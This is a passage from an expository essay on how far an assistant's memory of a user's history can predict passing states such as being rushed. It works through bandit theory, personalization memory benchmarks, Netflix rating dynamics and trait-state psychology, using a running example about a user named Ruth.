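Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, draw a different lesson from a case of this kind. One option succeeds 80% of the time. The other succeeds or fails depending on a hidden setting, which changes at random each round with equal odds of either result. Someone who could see the setting would succeed in 90% of rounds. Without seeing it, the best policy is to choose the first option every time and succeed in 80%. The learner's regret, measured against someone who sees the setting, therefore grows by 0.1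 per round even though no learner could do better. Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of regret is a poor way to judge learners.

They also point out that the second option can be described more simply as one that succeeds half the time. A learner could never tell the two descriptions apart. Likewise, if Ruth's messages never contain a cue, her record can't show whether she has hidden deadlines or is just fickle, because both kinds of user would leave the same pattern of reactions.

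Their criticism is fair if the aim is to rank learners, but the difference is still useful for a personal assistant. Nobody in their example knows the hidden setting, whereas Ruth knows that her budget is due in ten minutes. The loss of 0.3 per evening is the most an assistant could gain by learning this from her message or by asking her.

Min and Russo connect the fixed and changing cases with a single quantity, the *entropy rate* of the best action. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, and the entropy rate is roughly the uncertainty about the next best action that remains for someone who has seen all the previous ones. If the best action never changes, this rate is zero. If the best answer for Ruth is a fresh draw each evening, with odds of 30 to 70, the rate stays at 0.88 bits per evening, where a fair coin would give 1. Min and Russo prove that

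average regret ≤ √(Γ × entropy rate)

where Γ measures how much regret the learner accepts for each unit of information it gains about the best action.

This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a learner must lose anything. But they also construct problems with k options where the best option changes about once every τ rounds, and show that no learner can bring its average regret below a constant times σ√(k/τ). More experience can't overcome this lower limit, because the learner's information keeps going out of date.

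Some learning methods do worse than they need to in such conditions. Thompson sampling, a popular one, chooses each option with the estimated probability that it is the best. This is a good way to gather evidence when a state is fixed. On Ruth's evenings without a cue, it would send the bare formula at random on 30% of them and be wrong 42% of the time. Min and Russo call it futile to track a fast-changing state and suggest aiming for a simpler target that is good enough. In Ruth's case, that target is the single answer that does best on average.

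### How long an occasion lasts

Whether these results support using history depends on what counts as a round. Hong and colleagues say in a footnote that the fixed state could be a user's current task or preferences during one session, with a new state for the same user's next session. If so, their bound describes learning within a long conversation and does not guarantee that what the learner finds out about the state in one session will apply in the next.

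*Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) studies this arrangement. A website serves a series of visitors, each with a hidden type that stays fixed throughout the visit. If a visit consists of a single recommendation, the learner can't estimate the type, and an ordinary bandit method that ignores types is optimal. If visits are long enough, the learner can end up choosing almost as well as if it had known the type from the start. Earlier visits help by showing which reactions go together, for example that visitors who reject one article tend to like another.

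The same thing could happen in one of Ruth's conversations. Suppose her reaction to the first answer always shows whether she is in a hurry. If she gets ten answers each evening, the assistant would be wrong only on the first answer, on 30% of evenings, so 3% of all its answers would be wrong. If she gets only one answer each evening, 30% would still be wrong. Someone with ten minutes left is more likely to ask only one question.

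*Non-Stationary Latent Bandits*, a follow-up by Hong and colleagues, also considers a state that can change between any two rounds. They prove a bound that increases with the number of changes. If the chance of a change is the same in every round, the bound eventually grows faster than the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. They argue that changes are rare in many realistic applications. In one set of simulations the state changed about once every 200 rounds, which may suit shifts in someone's taste in films but is a poor model of deadlines.

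### Lasting features that stay hidden

By the argument so far, a user's history can inform an assistant about the present occasion only through something that lasts, either the feature itself or a habit that governs it. Persistence alone isn't enough, because a lasting feature also has to leave some trace in the record.

Suppose Ruth is red-green colour-blind, but in a year of questions about formulas, this has never affected what she wrote or which answer she preferred. As with the golf photos, the record is equally probable whether or not she is colour-blind, so reading all of it shouldn't change the assistant's estimate. When she then asks for a chart, the assistant draws profits in green and losses in red, which she may struggle to tell apart.

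Doob's theorem, a result in probability, states the condition precisely. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) explains that a learner that updates its beliefs correctly will settle on the true value of a fixed quantity if every possible value implies a different distribution of data. Any exceptions must have a total probability of zero under the learner's starting beliefs. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) restates the theorem for a hidden value that never changes and observations that are independent once that value is fixed, which matches our model of Ruth's evenings. Her colour blindness fails the condition as long as she asks only about formulas.

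The problem is familiar in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behaviour may fail to reveal goals. Two possible descriptions of a person's goals may differ only in their units, such as cents instead of dollars, which never affects what the person does. They may also differ in ways that would affect behaviour but haven't in the situations observed so far. Amin and Singh prove that a learner can resolve this second kind of uncertainty with a few well-chosen new situations. An assistant usually can't choose what Ruth will work on next, so it has to wait for her to ask for a chart.

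Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks. They split a person's reward into a lasting part, such as staying healthy or driving courteously, and a part specific to the task, such as parking the car. The learner proposes how to carry out each task, and the person demonstrates a better way whenever the plan is bad enough to surprise them. The learner finds out little about the lasting part from a run of similar tasks, but it also makes few mistakes on them. It is more likely to make a mistake on an unfamiliar task, and it can use the correction to improve.

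If d numbers describe the lasting part and losses of up to ε don't count as mistakes, the learner's total number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), even if an opponent picks the tasks. This is a strong result in favour of learning from experience. But Amin and colleagues can guarantee it because their learner always knows the task-specific part of the reward and has to discover only the part that never changes. If the person also had an unstated goal that differed for every task, the learner could go on making mistakes indefinitely.

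### Two assumptions that a critic can deny

A critic might say that requests are rarely as uninformative as Ruth's. *STALE* (2026) treats conversations as sparse evidence about a user's changing state, and argues that people's wording depends on their internal condition when they write. Even if Ruth always types the same four words, she may make more typing errors when she is rushed, or paste in a sheet with tomorrow's date at the top. Some facts, such as the day of the week in the example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, are hidden only because a system discards them.

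This objection doesn't change the loss formula, which already takes the request into account, but it does affect the size of the loss. Suppose a cue is right with probability c, whether or not Ruth is in a hurry. If c is 0.95, the assistant will be wrong on only 5% of evenings. If c is below 0.7, the cue is too weak to outweigh the fact that she usually has time, so the assistant should ignore it and accept an error rate of 30%. The critic therefore has to show that messages usually contain reliable cues, not just a faint trace of the user's mood in the wording.

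The other assumption is that nothing connects tonight's state to earlier evenings except Ruth's persistent features. States that carry over from one occasion to the next would break it. H would then stay in the formula, and the lowest possible loss would be

E[ min over a of E( L(a, θ, s) | θ, x, H ) ]

This loss can't be higher than the loss for an assistant that knows only θ and x, and it may be much lower. Suppose Ruth is still in a hurry on 30% of evenings, but her hurried evenings come in separate runs of exactly three, and the assistant learns after each evening whether she was in a hurry. It would then be wrong only on the first evening of each run, so its error rate would be 10% instead of 30%, even without any cue in her messages.

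## The case that passing states follow patterns history can learn

Ruth's hurry on Thursday had a cause, and many causes last for a while or recur. If she was rushed at seven o'clock, she probably still is at half past. If her employer wants a budget every Thursday, a few months of conversations will show that her Thursdays differ from other days. The argument that history can't reveal the present occasion depends on Ruth's persistent features being the only link between her state tonight and earlier evenings. That is false for many states, so an assistant that ignores earlier conversations may miss evidence about the user's current state.

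A user's history is stronger evidence of their passing state when the state lasts long compared with the gap between conversations, and when the assistant can see the circumstances that bring the state back.

### How long a state lingers

Let s be Ruth's departure from her usual level of, say, stress. It has variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between its value now and its value at some earlier time. The best linear prediction of the present value is ρ times the earlier one, so

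s(now) = ρ · s(then) + e

where e is the part that the earlier value doesn't predict. Since s has the same variance at both times and e is uncorrelated with s(then), σ² = ρ²σ² + Var(e). The variance that remains for someone who knows the earlier value exactly is therefore

Var(e) = σ²(1 − ρ²)

and the earlier value explains a share ρ² of the variance.

Suppose the correlation halves every three hours, which is close to the carry-over of 0.8 per hour in the earlier example. After t hours, ρ is 2^(−t/3) and the share explained is 2^(−2t/3). The table compares this with a slower state, such as trouble typing after a broken wrist, whose correlation halves every fourteen days. Both rates are invented for illustration.

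| Time since the assistant knew the state | Share explained, mood | Share explained, broken wrist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | over 99% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 99% |
| 1 day | under 0.01% | 91% |
| 1 week | effectively none | 50% |
| 1 month | effectively none | 5% |

In the earlier example about the level of detail Ruth wants, her state that evening kept the squared error from falling below 1. If her state lasted as long as the mood in the table, and she came back an hour after the assistant had learned it exactly, that minimum would be 0.37. If she came back a day later, it would effectively be 1 again. So a note about her mood is worth keeping for an afternoon at most, while a note about her wrist is worth keeping for weeks, as long as it is dated.

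A longer record doesn't slow this decay. If each state depends on the past only through the state just before it, and an assistant knows last night's state exactly, the thousand nights before don't improve its prediction for tonight, except by helping it estimate Ruth's usual level and how fast her moods fade. Older evidence helps a little more when each reading is unreliable. If half the variance in a reading is error, one reading from an hour ago explains 31% of the variance in her present mood instead of 63%, and two independent readings from that time explain 42%.

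An assistant can rarely observe a user's mood directly, but it may be able to infer it from the user's reactions. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (Trella, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner whose reward for each action depends partly on a hidden, lingering state. Suppose a long answer normally earns 6 from Ruth and loses a point for each unit of stress above her usual level. If tonight's long answer earned 4, she was probably about two units more stressed than usual, and the assistant can use that to predict her next reaction. The learner in the paper has to estimate all these quantities as it goes. If its estimates of past random error improve fast enough, its total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to k√T, where k is the number of past states that directly influence the next one, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

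This regret compares the learner with an ideal competitor that knows all the rules and all the past random errors but can't see the present state. Trella and colleagues reject a comparison with a competitor that can see the state, for much the same reason Liu and colleagues do. If the state is drawn afresh each round, no learner can match that competitor.

### Tracking a state that switches

Being in a hurry is closer to a condition that switches on and off than to a level that fades. Hong and colleagues describe such states with a transition matrix, which lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state by the next round. Ruth's might look like this:

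| | Hurried tomorrow | Unhurried tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried tonight | 65% | 35% |
| Unhurried tonight | 15% | 85% |

Over a long period she would be in a hurry on 30% of evenings, as in the earlier examples, but those evenings would tend to fall close together.

The learner never sees the state. It keeps a probability for each possible state s, and after taking action A(t) and receiving reward R(t) it computes the probability of each state s′ in the next round:

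P(t + 1, s′) ∝ Σ P(t, s) · P(R(t) | A(t), s) · P(s′ | s), adding over all s

The update first gives more weight to the states that make the observed reaction likely, then uses the transition matrix to carry the result forward to the next round. The sign ∝ means the learner rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose the assistant starts with a 30% chance that Ruth is in a hurry and sends her a full explanation. She responds with a thumbs-down, which she gives to 80% of explanations when she is hurried and 10% when she isn't. The chance that she was in a hurry is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. The chance that she will be in a hurry tomorrow is 0.77 × 65% + 0.23 × 15%, or 54%, so the assistant should send only the formula then. If she stays away, the forecast falls to 42% for the following evening and 36% for the one after, and gradually approaches 30%.

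The first two views of history correspond to particular transition matrices. If every state is certain to continue, Ruth's state is fixed, and evidence about it accumulates as long as she uses the assistant. If both rows of the matrix are 30% and 70%, tomorrow's forecast is 30% whatever she did tonight. Real states can fall anywhere between these extremes, and a single user will have states of each kind.

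With Ruth's matrix, even perfect feedback leaves a good deal of error. If the assistant found out after each evening whether she had been in a hurry, its best policy would be to assume that tonight is like last night. It would be wrong on 21% of evenings instead of 30%, and knowing about earlier evenings wouldn't lower this figure. If she wrote only every other evening, the gain would disappear. The record would still improve the forecast, since after a hurried evening the next one she wrote on would also be hurried in 47.5% of cases, well above her average. But that is below half, so the assistant should explain every time, as it would have done without the record, and be wrong 30% of the time.

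Hong and colleagues prove that the learner's expected regret over n rounds is at most a constant times

n^(2/3) · √(|S| · L · log n)

where |S| is the number of possible states and L is the expected number of unbroken stretches spent in a single state. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound per round shrinks only if L grows more slowly than n^(2/3). Going from 1,000 rounds to 8,000, for example, would have to bring fewer than four times as many stretches. With a constant chance of a change each evening there would be about eight times as many, which is why the bound guarantees nothing in that case.

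Hong and colleagues call their analysis conservative. They derive the bound from a simpler method that uses only a recent window of rewards, while their own method keeps all of them. A better proof might well give a tighter bound for states that change occasionally. But no proof could show that the average regret vanishes for a state like Ruth's hurry, because the assistant was wrong on 21% of evenings even when it had her matrix and all her past states.

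They tested the method on film ratings from 1,353 people, whom they sorted into five clusters by taste. They then built artificial "superusers", each from five real people, one per cluster. A superuser had the tastes of one of the five for about 400 rounds on average and then switched to another. In each of the 2,000 rounds, the learner recommended one of 20 films. Learners given the clusters found in a separate half of the ratings earned higher rewards than methods that detect a change and then restart from scratch, especially in the early rounds.

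This is good evidence that a learner can recognise a state faster if it already knows which kinds of state exist. But a superuser that switches about every 400 choices is more like a family sharing an account than one person with passing moods. The learner had hundreds of reactions to notice each switch and benefit from it, whereas Ruth often gives only one in an evening.

### Circumstances that come back

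A lingering state becomes less useful for prediction as the gap between conversations grows, but a recurring circumstance can be just as informative after a month away. Suppose Ruth writes from Monday to Friday and is in a hurry on 90% of Thursdays and 15% of other evenings, which again makes 30% overall. An assistant that has learned this pattern and knows what day it is should send the bare formula on Thursdays and explain on the other days, and it will be wrong on 14% of evenings. An assistant with the same record but no access to the date can't apply the pattern and will be wrong on 30%.

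Economists have built this kind of pattern into the model of repeated choice described earlier, in which each person's tastes, β(n), are the same on every occasion. Łukawska, Jensen and Rodrigues (2022), in *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model*, add a shift that depends on visible circumstances c(t):

β(n, t) = β(n) + μ(c(t))

A neural network learns the function μ from everyone's choices together. Tastes can now differ from one occasion to the next, but only because the circumstances differ, since the rule connecting circumstances to tastes stays fixed.

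The model was fitted to 119,448 bicycle trips by 8,555 people around Copenhagen, using three circumstances: whether it was dark, whether the trip was practical or for leisure, and how much rain had fallen in the previous hour. In daylight, riders on practical trips gave about 25% more weight to a route's length than riders on leisure trips. On leisure trips, darkness reduced the appeal of routes near water by about 40%. Accounting for these sizeable shifts in taste improved the predictions only modestly. The model with circumstances predicted the chosen route in 40.7% of cases, against 38.4% for the model with fixed tastes.

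Because everyone shares the same rule, the model can predict how a person will ride in the rain from how other people have. An assistant could likewise learn from other users, before Ruth's first deadline, that people with deadlines tend to want short answers. It would need only a sign of the deadline, not her personal history. The drawback is that a cyclist who enjoys the rain gets the same shift as everyone else. Łukawska and colleagues suggest letting the shift depend on personal characteristics too. A long personal record would help an assistant learn how someone differs from the common pattern.

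### Matching a preference to its context

Some rules apply to only one person and can be learned only from that person's history. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who, after past disagreements, wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, but embraces computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. An assistant that has seen both collaborations should be able to tell which approach to take when the researcher mentions either name again.

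CUPID tests this with 756 histories of simulated users. For each user, a language model invented eight people, places, tools or activities and paired each one with a preference of the user's about how the assistant should work. Every conversation opens with a request that mentions one of them. The user doesn't state the preference, but keeps pointing out problems until a response fully satisfies it. The model under test reads eight such conversations and then a new request that mentions something from at least one of them. It predicts what the user will want this time and, in a separate task, writes a response.

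Kim and colleagues break each preference into a short checklist and compare it with the model's guess. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, is high only if the guess covers the items on the list and adds little else. For the written responses, GPT-4o gave marks from 1 to 10. Five of the ten models they tested scored as follows:

| Model | Guess, all eight conversations | Guess, relevant conversations only | Response, all eight conversations | Response, preference supplied |
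|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 76.3 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 70.8 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 71.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 65.8 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 52.5 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

The models could nearly always write a suitable response when given the preference, and they guessed it much better from only the relevant conversations. Much of the difficulty was therefore finding which part of the history applied. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst guesses and found that 86% used a preference from the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B more often ignored the history and guessed from the request alone.

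The models also relied heavily on the latest conversations. GPT-4o scored 48.4 on histories in which the user had changed their mind about the same person or tool, and 38.3 on those in which the user held opposite preferences in two different contexts. Favouring recent evidence makes sense when a preference drifts or a mood lingers, but not when an earlier context returns, such as when the user works with Dr. Chen again after a month with Dr. Park.

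All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published CUPID scores for newer ones, so these figures are weak evidence of what current assistants can do. In more recent work on memory systems, *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that a memory kept in files helped an assistant choose the way of interacting that a user wanted, but still failed to confine preferences to the contexts where they applied. CUPID also omits the question of whether to use a remembered preference at all, which *PairPref* (2026) tests separately.

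Even a perfect CUPID score wouldn't show that an assistant can predict a passing state. Every preference in the benchmark depends on a single factor, which the user names in the request. Such a contextual preference is a lasting fact about the user, and the only part that varies is stated in the request. In Ruth's case, the equivalent would be a message that mentioned the deadline.

### Working out the current state from old evidence

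Some requests make the relevant history harder to find. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that works out a user's current state from scattered evidence. In one example, a programmer says in a single conversation that they like concise code and that their current project must work with Python 3.9. A system that stores both remarks as one note may apply the Python requirement to every later project, or lose the preference for concise code when the project ends.

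QUMem first divides the history into episodes. A small language model compares each user message with the one before and starts a new episode when the subject changes. A larger model then reads each episode three times, once to extract facts, once for preferences and once for broader principles. From conversations about exercise, it might record that the user joined a swimming club, that they prefer classes with a supportive atmosphere, and that they generally choose low-pressure exercise. Each entry keeps its position in the history and a link to the messages that support it.

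When a request arrives, three agents (separate calls to a language model with different instructions) work in turn. The first lists the information needed about the user. The second turns this list into searches and decides whether to look among the facts, preferences or principles. The third reads the results and describes the user's current state, including how their preferences have changed and which ones apply now. The model that answers the user receives both the request and this description.

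Wang and colleagues tested QUMem on PersonaMem, a benchmark in which a model with access to a long history picks the best of four responses. Using GPT-4o-mini, QUMem was right 61.0% of the time, against 53.0% for Mem0, the best of three rival memory systems. With Gemini-3.5-flash, the scores were 70.6% and 63.3%. The improvement with GPT-4o-mini was largest on questions that applied old information to a new situation, where QUMem scored 59.3% and Mem0 42.5%. Removing the three agents' work cut the overall score from 61.0% to 54.5%, which supports the idea that interpreting old evidence matters as well as storing it.

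On KnowU-Bench, where an agent must act on a user's habits on a mobile phone, QUMem succeeded in 17.4% of tasks and Mem0 in 12.8%. With GPT-4o-mini, QUMem also scored lower on PersonaMem's longest histories (56.2%) than on its shortest (66.4%). The longest histories were about thirty times as long, but the mix of questions also differed.

Wang and colleagues use "current state" narrowly, to mean information about the user that the history supports and that applies to the present request. PersonaMem's questions are mainly about facts the user has shared and preferences that have changed over time. The results therefore show that careful interpretation helps a system keep up with lasting and drifting features, but they don't test whether it can detect a mood or a deadline that has left no trace in the history.

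### What a learned pattern can and can't supply

The earlier argument concluded that history adds nothing about Ruth's state tonight if the assistant already knows her persistent features and has tonight's request. This still holds when her states follow a pattern. Her habit of being rushed on Thursdays is a persistent feature, and the assistant can see tonight's date. A long history helps the assistant learn the habit, but once it has, rereading conversations from past Thursdays won't help it decide whether this one is an exception.

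As we saw earlier, states that carry over contradict the idea that only lasting traits are worth keeping. Plans are a more useful exception because they don't fade as moods do. If Ruth says on Tuesday that a budget is due on Thursday at eight, the remark is more useful to the assistant on Thursday evening than on Tuesday. A system that kept only her lasting traits would therefore give worse answers.

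We can put the two kinds of pattern together. Suppose visible circumstances explain a share c of the variance in Ruth's state, and the rest lingers with correlation ρ. For an assistant that knows the rule and knew her previous state exactly, the variance that remains is

σ² · (1 − c) · (1 − ρ²)

If c is 40% and the correlation halves every three hours, 22% of the variance remains when she returns after an hour and 60% when she returns after a day. More months of history would improve a real assistant's estimates of the rule and the rate of decay, bringing the remaining variance closer to these figures but never below them.

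To predict more of the passing states that history alone cannot, the assistant needs more information about the user's current situation. Suppose Ruth is always in a hurry after her manager phones with a last-minute request. The assistant could learn this pattern perfectly from her past complaints and still not know that her manager called ten minutes ago. Access to her calendar would show it any deadlines entered there, but not the call.

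## How much of what matters changes within one person

Ruth's hurried evenings have caused problems so far because the examples were written that way. Whether a long memory is nearly enough for real users depends on how much wants vary from person to person, compared with how much they vary within one person from one occasion to the next.

The best evidence would come from people who made the same request to an assistant many times and showed each time which response suited them, but such data are scarce. Far more data are available from film ratings, personality research and studies of travel choices. A few small studies have also asked people to judge the same chatbot answers, or similar material, more than once.

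### A hundred million film ratings

Netflix released over 100 million dated ratings for a public competition to improve its recommendations. About 480,000 customers had given these ratings to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) used them to study how people's ratings change over time. Koren's models had to predict the last ratings in each customer's record. Koren measured their accuracy by the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted and actual number of stars.

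Koren tried giving old film ratings less weight than recent ones, at many discount rates and in two kinds of model. Predictions improved as the discount got smaller and were best with no discount. Customers' tastes changed over the years, but many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped the models learn which films appeal to the same people. This is good evidence for keeping a long history, at least for films.

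Koren instead kept every rating and modelled what was different about the time when the customer gave it. The simplest model ignores the match between a person's tastes and a film. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* does 0.5 better than average, and Joe is a critical viewer who rates films 0.3 lower than most people, the model predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9. Koren then added effects of time:

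prediction = m + b(u) + α(u) · dev(u, t) + b(u, t) + b(i) + b(i, period)

Here m is the overall average, b(u) is user u's usual deviation from it, and b(i) is film i's. The term α(u) · dev(u, t) lets the user's level drift gradually, and b(i, period) lets the film's popularity change every ten weeks or so. The remaining term, b(u, t), is a separate adjustment for each user on each day.

| Effects in the model | Error in stars |
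|---|---|
| Fixed levels for users and films | 0.9799 |
| Films' popularity can change | 0.9771 |
| Users' levels can also drift gradually | 0.9731 |
| The same, with a more flexible curve for the drift | 0.9714 |
| Gradual drift and a separate adjustment for each user and day | 0.9605 |
| Flexible drift and a separate adjustment for each user and day | 0.9603 |
| Gradual drift, daily adjustments and a rating scale that varies by day | 0.9555 |

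The competition's entries fell within a narrow range, so these small differences matter. Netflix's own system, which did match films to people's tastes, had an error of 0.9514. The daily adjustments lowered the error by 0.0126, about three times as much as modeling gradual drift did. With those adjustments in the model, a more flexible curve for the drift made almost no difference.

Koren found that the ratings a customer gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value. This could reflect the customer's mood, the influence of each rating on the next, or a different member of the household using the account. Only mood is a transient feature of one person, so the improvement from adjusting predictions for each day does not measure how much moods matter.

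Koren also looked for recurring patterns over time, such as differences between weekends and working days, and found none that helped much with prediction. This is some evidence against the idea that an assistant can learn when a user's temporary needs will return. But people have less reason to rate films differently on a Thursday than to want quick answers when a weekly budget is due.

### Why it helps to model a day that won't come back

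The average customer rated films on 40 different days, so the model learns about 40 daily adjustments per person. None of them applies to a new day. When predicting a rating for a day without data, the model sets the adjustment to zero, which treats the day as ordinary. In *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009), part of the winning team's account of its methods, Koren explains that the adjustments are still useful as "a kind of data cleaning" that keeps unusual days from distorting the estimate of a person's lasting tastes.

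Suppose a customer who normally gives films 3 stars rates one film on each of nine ordinary days and gives each a 3. On the tenth day she is in a generous mood and gives nine films a 4. A model without daily adjustments averages the 18 ratings to 3.5, so it overestimates her usual level by half a star. A model that counts each day equally estimates 3.1. Koren's model penalises large adjustments, so its estimate would fall between the two. If the films she rated on the tenth day were all westerns, the model without daily adjustments would also overestimate how much she likes westerns.

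Part of the improvement may come from training data that included other ratings a customer made on the same day as the one being predicted. This sometimes happened because the organisers divided each customer's latest ratings at random and let competitors train their models on some of them. Koren says many of the test ratings fell on days with no other known rating, but the error figures combine these with the rest.

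Data cleaning would also help an assistant's memory. If an assistant can tell on Friday that Thursday was an exception, Thursday's thumbs-down needn't weaken its note that Ruth likes explanations. Modelling passing states would therefore be useful even if the assistant could never predict one. However, Koren's model can detect a day when a customer rated films generously because the customer rated several that day, and Ruth may react to only one answer in an evening.

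Some differences between days are not changes in the person. Koren's team later added to the model the number of films a customer had rated that day, which lowered the error from 0.9555 to 0.9278, a larger improvement than all the effects in the table combined. Koren's explanation is that people who rate many films at once are mostly rating ones they saw long ago, and that they tend to remember a given film only if they loved it or, for some notorious films, only if they hated it. Their tastes are the same as on any other day, but they are rating a different selection of films. An assistant could misread Ruth's record in the same way if she brought it harder problems at weekends.

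More fundamentally, these figures can't settle the question for assistants because a daily adjustment raises or lowers all of a customer's ratings together, so it doesn't change which film they would like best. Koren's full model also allows tastes to vary by day, along as many as 200 dimensions. Its error was 0.8799, compared with 0.8911 for a similar model without time effects. But this improvement of 0.0112 includes the effects of changes in how generously customers rate, changes in films' popularity and gradual drift, so we don't know how much of it came from people wanting different films on different days.

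### The magic barrier

People often disagree with their own earlier ratings, which limits how accurately any system can predict them. Researchers who study recommender systems call this limit the *magic barrier*. Suppose that if we asked the same person to rate the same film many times, the ratings would vary around their average with variance σ². The best single prediction is the average, and even that leaves an error of

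magic barrier = √(average of σ² over all pairs of a person and a film)

This is the film-rating version of the error that remained in our earlier example after the assistant had learned Ruth's usual level.

In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) asked 67 people to rate five film and television trailers five times each on a five-star scale. Participants also watched other trailers, which made it harder to remember their earlier ratings. In 213 of the 335 person-trailer pairs, the person changed their rating at least once. Jasberg and Sizov used those 213 pairs to calculate a barrier of 0.733 stars. If we include the other 122 pairs, which have zero variance, the barrier falls to about 0.58 stars.

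They then estimated a barrier for Netflix by giving each rating in the competition's test data a variance drawn at random from the distribution in their own experiment. The estimated barrier was 0.669 stars, and the winning entry's error was 0.857. Squaring both figures suggests that about 61% of the winner's squared error came from customers' own inconsistency, so better knowledge of their lasting tastes would remove at most 39%. This is a rough estimate because nobody measured how consistent Netflix's customers were. People who rate trailers repeatedly for a survey may be more or less consistent than people who rate films they chose to watch.

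The magic barrier applies only to systems that make one prediction for each person and film, whatever the occasion. Some of the variation around a person's average is error, but some may come from passing states, such as being too tired for a slow film. A system that could detect tiredness might predict ratings more accurately than the barrier allows.

Many systems don't make this distinction. *Understand your Users* (Hawat, Al Jurdi et al., 2025) separates outside influences on a user's feelings from pleasant surprises and incidental errors. It also reviews existing filters, some of which treat a low rating as noise if it comes from someone who usually gives high ones. Such a filter would discard the data from Ruth's Thursday, as would the rule about isolated contradictions in *PersonaMem-v3*.

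### Separating passing states from error

We saw earlier that latent state-trait theory can separate passing states from error when people answer several questions on each occasion. The theory, which Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed, divides a score Y into three parts:

Y = ξ + ζ + ε

The trait, ξ, is the score we would expect from this person on average over all the situations they might be in. The occasion part, ζ, is the difference made by the situation they are actually in, including their own way of responding to it. The last part, ε, is measurement error. The three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

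Var(Y) = Var(ξ) + Var(ζ) + Var(ε)

The *consistency* of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the trait, Var(ξ)/Var(Y). Its *occasion specificity* is the share that comes from the occasion, Var(ζ)/Var(Y). The two shares add up to the measure's reliability, and the rest of the variance is error.

In the simplest case, researchers can estimate all three variances from two similar questions that people answer on at least two occasions. Answers to different questions on different occasions share only the trait, so their covariance is Var(ξ). If the answers come from the same occasion, they also share the state, and their covariance is Var(ξ) + Var(ζ). Suppose two questions about stress each have a variance of 10, with a covariance of 8 on the same evening and 3 on different evenings. The trait accounts for 3, the occasion for 5 and error for 2, which gives a consistency of 0.3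 and an occasion specificity of 0.5.

Asking a single question on two evenings would only show that the trait accounts for 3 and everything else for 7. Re-rating experiments have the same limitation, so they can't show how much of the magic barrier a better-informed system could overcome.

Mood questionnaires tend to have low consistency and high occasion specificity, while the reverse is true of personality questionnaires. Even so, the situation in which people answer usually has some effect on their personality scores.

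Consistency is easy to misread because it depends on how much the people in the sample differ. In a more varied group, the trait variance in the example might be 13 instead of 3. Consistency would then rise from 0.3 to 0.65, although nobody's stress would be any steadier. An assistant that already knew a user's trait would face the same occasion variance of 5 in both groups. So even when consistency is high and history is useful for telling users apart, each user's stress may still vary a lot between occasions.

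In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*, Fleeson (2001) measured this kind of variation in everyday life. Participants in three studies reported their current behaviour several times a day for two to three weeks, a method called experience sampling. The reports covered the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality, including extraversion and conscientiousness. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. Yet each person's average levels and amount of variation were almost perfectly stable.

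Fleeson and Gallagher (2009) later combined 15 such studies, with nearly 500 participants and more than 20,000 reports. People's scores on personality questionnaires predicted their average behaviour fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.56. If the same is true of what people want from an assistant, a long history will show a user's average and how much they usually vary, but at any given time they could be almost anywhere in their range.

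Persistent features seem to play a larger role in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), a study of messages written by language models. It reports intraclass correlations, which measure the share of variance in ratings that lies between people. Most fell between 0.54 and 0.82, including 0.82 for how scared a message made people feel, 0.67 for sadness, and 0.61 for how effective the message seemed. The correlation for perceived empathy was only 0.23, possibly because empathy depends more on the individual message or because participants rated it on a finer scale.

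Some people give high ratings to everything, which raises the intraclass correlation but doesn't show which message would be best for them. Similarly, a generous Netflix customer's average rating doesn't help in choosing which film to recommend. Ratings and questionnaires mostly measure how much people like things or how they usually behave. They are useful evidence that people vary, but an assistant needs to know how often that variation changes which response is best.

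### Tastes that vary from choice to choice

Choices come closer to answering that question, because people have to give up one thing to get another. In the standard economic model described earlier, a commuter gives the same weights to fare and journey time on every trip. Krueger and colleagues also set out a model in which the weights can vary:

β(n, t) = μ(n) + γ(n, t)

Person n's average taste, μ(n), stays fixed. Their departure from it on occasion t, γ(n, t), is a new random draw each time. If B is the variance of μ between people and W is the variance of γ within a person, then W/(B + W) is the share of variation in taste that remains once we know the person's average.

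Krueger and colleagues tested their method on simulated choices, so they don't estimate this share for real people. Łukawska and colleagues cite research by Hess and Giergiczny, which found that tastes vary mostly between people, and that allowing for variation within a person improves the model's fit. They also cite a study in which the improvement was minor. A small improvement in prediction doesn't prove that W is small, because someone predicting the next choice doesn't know γ in advance and their best guess about the person's taste is still μ(n).

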